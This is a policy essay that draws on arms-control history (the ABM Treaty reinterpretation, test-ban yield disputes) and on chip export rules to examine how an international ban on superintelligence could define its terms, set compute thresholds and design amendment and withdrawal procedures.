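### Rereading the ABM Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range nuclear missiles. It forbade both countries to "develop, test, or deploy" anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. It defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

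That list left out lasers. The two governments dealt with future technology in a side text, Agreed Statement D, which appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985). Under it, limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace the listed components "would be subject to discussion". For years, American officials told Congress and allied governments that the ban on testing in space applied to lasers too.

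In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan wanted a shield against missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which might use lasers in space. On October 6, 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty let the United States develop and test such weapons but not deploy them. Officials had arrived at this interpretation while looking for room in the treaty for a programme they already had. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan later that week that the interpretation "came to light" while they were exploring the treaty for the boundaries of the SDI programme.

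*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which supported the new reading, made the serious argument that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's definition already covered future technology. Defenders of the traditional reading could answer that "currently" made the list a set of examples. On their reading, Agreed Statement D still had a use because it governed the deployment of lasers at fixed sites on land.

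Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, thought the legal question ambiguous. But the day after the broadcast, he warned in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the new method of reading could backfire. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The accusation relied on the purpose of the treaty as a whole, because another side text allowed, without qualification, large radars for tracking objects in space. If the United States read its own obligations one sentence at a time, the Soviet Union could do the same.

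Reagan compromised in October 1985. His White House directive, *NSDD 192*, called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within its existing plan, so the exact boundary didn't matter for the moment. That satisfied few people in Congress. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad interpretation in a 1987 study, although both countries had kept to the narrow one for 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. Senator Sam Nunn accused Sofaer of misrepresenting what officials had told the Senate in 1972. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that Nunn also warned Reagan that an abrupt change would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions".

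Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and in July 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it. The treaty's own Standing Consultative Commission had done little. The two governments could use it to consider "situations which may be considered ambiguous", but it could not rule on them. Congress used its own record of the 1972 hearings and its control of funding to hold the government to what it had said then. A ban on superintelligence would also bind governments that have no independent legislature, so this check might not work in every country.

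The disputed line affected SDI in the meantime. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, a record of White House talks in early 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that engineers had planned one SDI test as an interception and then redesigned it "to miss". The redesign kept the test within the narrow reading, though engineers can presumably learn much of what a hit would teach them from a deliberate near miss.

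An AI ban could repeat the mistake in the ABM definition if it defined forbidden training by listing the methods in use when it was written. MIRI's draft avoids this by extending its definition of a training run to "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" and noting that developers may create new methods.

### A ban on explosions that does not define an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026), but it doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The negotiators left the definition out deliberately, partly because a technical boundary would have shown weapons laboratories exactly how close they could come to a banned test.

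Laboratories work close to that boundary. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Evans notes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT* that the treaty does not cover these experiments or computer simulations. In a hydronuclear test, a chain reaction starts but can release as little energy as a few kilograms of explosive. The United States reads the treaty as a "zero yield" ban, which forbids hydronuclear tests too. In 2016 the five main nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose, but they did not define "nuclear explosion" either.

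In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia had carried out such tests or had only prepared a site for them, Ashley would only say that it had the "capability", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019). Neither the United States nor Russia could prove its case. The international monitoring network can detect an unmuffled explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT, but a hydronuclear test can be tens of thousands of times smaller. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it enters into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it.

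The undefined phrase has still been useful. As of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a full nuclear test since 1998. The argument over yield concerns experiments so small that a country gains relatively little by cheating on them, and nobody disputes that a 10-kiloton blast is an explosion. "Superintelligence" has no such undisputed case. The question of whether GPT-6 Astra already matches people suggests that governments would be arguing about the most valuable systems anyone had built.

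### Thirteen years of argument over 150 kilotons

Scher and colleagues expect numerical caps to prevent disputes over the interpretation of words, and they cite as one precedent the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Nobody argued about what 150 meant, but from 1976, when the limit took effect in practice, until the late 1980s, Americans argued among themselves and with the Soviet Union about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it.

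The United States had to estimate the yield of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached distant instruments. Seismologists used a formula of this kind:

m = a + b × log10(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and b is about 0.8. The value of a depends on the rock. Hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the old, hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. If an analyst's value of a were 0.3 too low, the estimated yield would be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of roughly 355.

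American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations, while many seismologists thought the same data were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the government revised its method, which reduced its estimates of Soviet yields.

The treaty's protocol addressed this by requiring both countries to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of past tests for calibration, but only after ratification. The United States didn't ratify the treaty until 1990, so for most of the dispute it had no right to the data that could have settled the question. In 1988 each country measured an explosion on the other's territory, using a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the yield from its speed. A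 new protocol gave both countries the right to make such measurements at larger tests, and the treaty entered into force.

Compute limits are open to the same kind of dispute. The earlier estimates for gpt-oss-120b, of 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, differ by almost as much as the disputed nuclear yields. Members of a ban could calibrate their methods in advance by having American and Chinese inspectors count the operations in the same small training run and compare their totals. They could also agree on how much error to allow. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended excesses a year would not count as violations. But developers may start to treat a published tolerance as part of the limit.

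With capability tests, whoever chooses the method of measurement has even more power. A regulator could let a dangerous model through without changing the pass mark, by choosing software that keeps the model's score low. A treaty that sets the pass mark but lets each government choose the testing method would do very little to limit what governments can allow.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

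Nvidia's response to the American limits on chip exports shows how engineers can comply with a numerical limit and still defeat its purpose. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits, a score of 4,800 for processing power and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia reduced the speed to 400, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800.

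The October 2023 rewrite dropped the limit on data exchange, so a chip as powerful as the A800 needed a licence regardless of how fast it exchanged data with other chips. It also added a measure of processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from selling small, efficient chips that buyers could combine. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its type would have come under the new controls. The H20 was slow at the arithmetic that dominates training. But the controls did not measure memory speed, so Nvidia could give it faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model.

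The same government later relaxed its limits. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has more than three times the processing power that triggers the main restriction. From October 2023 to December 2025, the US government tightened its controls twice and loosened them twice, and no other country had a vote. Being able to change the rules quickly allowed officials to respond to the A800, but it also allowed a later administration to relax the limits in return for money.

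### A renamed technology and a dropped pledge

According to Common Dreams, Trump announced on September 22, 2026, that American government documents would call all AI "super intelligence". He complained that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and hoped the rest of the world would adopt the new term. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express, calls the renaming a rhetorical gesture that changes nothing of substance.

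It could matter to a treaty, though. If governments signed a one-sentence ban on "superintelligence", American officials could point out that the word covers spam filters in their documents. They could then argue that the sentence was only an aspiration, since no government could have meant to ban spam filters. Under international law, one party can't change a treaty's meaning by changing its own vocabulary. But courts and diplomats start from a word's ordinary meaning, which can change if a large government uses the word differently for long enough.

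Drafters can protect themselves by defining the term in the treaty, as MIRI does, and by adding that national usage doesn't affect the definition. ControlAI's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill also have their own definitions, so the directive wouldn't change what they forbid. Short public statements and summit declarations are at greater risk because they tend to use the word without defining it. They might otherwise help interpreters understand a later treaty.

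Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 rather than reinterpreting it. The company had promised in the policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company acting alone has a reason for this, since pausing might let a less careful rival take the lead. But the decision to pause now depends on how close the competition is as well as on how dangerous the model is.

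Anthropic could make the change because it had written the pledge itself and didn't need any outsider's agreement. A worldwide ban is supposed to remove the excuse by stopping the rivals too, but it can do so only if the procedure for changing the text prevents members from rewriting their obligations on their own.

### Procedures for moving a line

Laws and drafts give this power to very different people:

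| Text | Who can move the line | Who can stop the change | What they cannot change this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the European Commission | the European Parliament or the Council, normally within three months | the underlying test of "high-impact capabilities" |
| Sanders–Casar bill | the head of a new department, every year | Congress, by passing another law | the definition of superintelligence |
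| ControlAI's draft | the Home Secretary | either House of Parliament | the definition of superintelligence and the four listed skills |
| MIRI's agreement | the Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council | the United States or China | the general ban on superintelligence |

European Union legislators can let the Commission amend parts of a law through delegated acts. The Commission can use these to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. An amendment takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council (the body of national governments) objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. They can also withdraw the Commission's power to make amendments. This procedure is quick for European law and leaves elected politicians in control, but the Commission can raise the threshold as easily as lower it.

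The yearly adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill at least keeps officials from forgetting the pause threshold. But unless the bill also specifies the direction of the change, a president who wanted to encourage superintelligence could appoint someone to raise the threshold until the pause covered nothing. Congress would then need a new law to reverse the decision, and the president could veto it.

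ControlAI's draft makes some changes harder than others. The Home Secretary can add a supplier of computing power to the monitored list without a vote, but both Houses of Parliament have to approve a removal. The Home Secretary must also keep the four listed skills, and needs a vote of both Houses to add a fifth. (The draft evidently intends the same for new accelerants, but a numbering error refers to the wrong subsection.)

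Other changes would become law unless either House rejected them, and the Commons last rejected such a regulation in 1979. This easier procedure covers the precautions that developers must take and the tests that count as evidence of a better skill. The Home Secretary could therefore weaken the precautions more easily than add a skill, although the draft would require a published explanation of why the remaining precautions were adequate.

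Adding a skill deserves the harder procedure because it would greatly extend the criminal law. The power to add skills lets ministers keep up with technology, but they could also use it to forbid ordinary work. If the Home Secretary listed computer programming, anyone who deliberately trained a model to program materially better could face life imprisonment. Parliament can't normally amend a regulation, so members who wanted a narrower version could only accept or reject it as written.

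In MIRI's agreement, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent.

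The veto favours whichever country wants a looser limit, because the agreement has to lower its thresholds as methods improve, and the old number stays if the council is deadlocked. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year and one member blocks every reduction for four years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that would have taken 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. By blocking the reductions, that country would have loosened the ban about eightyfold.

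### Making a line hard to loosen

The simplest remedy for a deadlock is to make the training limit fall by default. The treaty could lower it by a factor of three every year unless both council members voted to hold it, so a veto would keep the reductions going. The limit would fall from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. The schedule would need a floor, perhaps at MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22, which it would reach in a little over four years. Without a floor, it would eventually outlaw training runs that no government could detect. The council should also be able to suspend the schedule if research restrictions stopped training methods from improving, since further cuts would then forbid harmless models for no benefit.

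Countries could abuse a rule that makes a limit easier to tighten than to loosen. A country could demand a lower limit because its rival had more to lose, or use repeated emergency changes to close a particular laboratory. The treaty could restrict each emergency change to at most a threefold cut and require the Director-General to publish the evidence for it. MIRI's draft should also specify that the 30-day power can only tighten limits. As written, a Director-General could conceivably argue that a delay in raising a limit, for example to train a defensive model, was a security risk.

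The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has tested procedures for making small and large changes. Its members can tighten the timetable for phasing out a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, if that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a large majority lower its FLOP limit but require ratification for a new category of forbidden AI. But the United States and China would have to give up their vetoes over the limit, and I doubt that either would.

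Panels of experts could advise whoever makes these decisions, and would help most when the dispute is about a fact. Seismologists came to agree on the yields of Soviet nuclear tests once they had better data, and a panel could similarly estimate how much compute a dangerous ability now takes. Experts are less useful when a text has two defensible meanings. In 1985 the White House had many lawyers to consult on the ABM Treaty, and Nitze reported that they fell into two camps. A panel asked whether a model "greatly exceeds" people would probably split too, with each government favouring the experts who agreed with it.

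Sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date, can strengthen or weaken a ban depending on what expires. ControlAI's emergency orders last at most six months, so companies don't stay bound by an order that nobody has reconsidered. If a training limit expired this way too, a single member could end it by refusing to renew it. It is safer to let exemptions expire and keep the limits in force. For instance, a permit to train a large medical model could lapse after two years, and its holder would have to show again that the model was safe.

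Governments can also settle an ambiguity by agreeing on a more exact text. In the 1987 meeting, the State Department had an option to replace the disputed words of the ABM Treaty with physical thresholds. Lasers above a certain power and size of optics, and interceptors above a certain speed, would count as restricted components. Weinberger did not want to start "haggling with the Soviets over how many watts" a laser could have. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, thought the idea would have been good in 1981 but had become "a swamp". By 1987 each side knew which of its projects a given number would stop.

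The two countries did try this a decade later for defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty had never clearly separated from defences against strategic ones. Under agreed statements signed in 1997, a system with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would be free of the treaty's limits, but its owner could not test it against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. Each country would still judge its own compliance for faster interceptors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The statements needed ratification, which the United States never gave.

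An AI treaty would do better to settle such questions before its members have projects to protect, and to let a standing body adopt technical clarifications without ratification. These could cover whether synthetic data counts towards a training run, or which fields belong in a list of "most domains", but they should not extend to the central prohibition. In 1995 a US Senate committee proposed its own definition of which systems the ABM Treaty covered, and *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate* objects that this would have bypassed the treaty's amendment procedure. A technical body with too broad a mandate could likewise change an AI treaty for every member without an amendment.

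When clarification fails, somebody has to rule on the dispute quickly. The argument over the ABM Treaty lasted almost eight years, whereas 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. MIRI's draft includes a process for resolving disputes, partly so that members don't resort to force too soon. The most important part of that process would be the rule that applies until a ruling is made. If the stricter reading applied during that time, a government would gain nothing by inventing an interpretation and prolonging the argument. A rival could abuse this rule by challenging every legal project, so the treaty should set a deadline of perhaps 30 days and let the project continue if the complaint fails.

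A government could escape all of these rules by withdrawing from the treaty. The ABM Treaty let either country withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and each country was the sole judge of that. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew the following June. Great powers are unlikely to sign a ban on superintelligence without a similar clause. A country that left with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Drafters could require a longer notice period and keep inspectors at the country's data centres until its last day, so that the other members had time to respond before training began.
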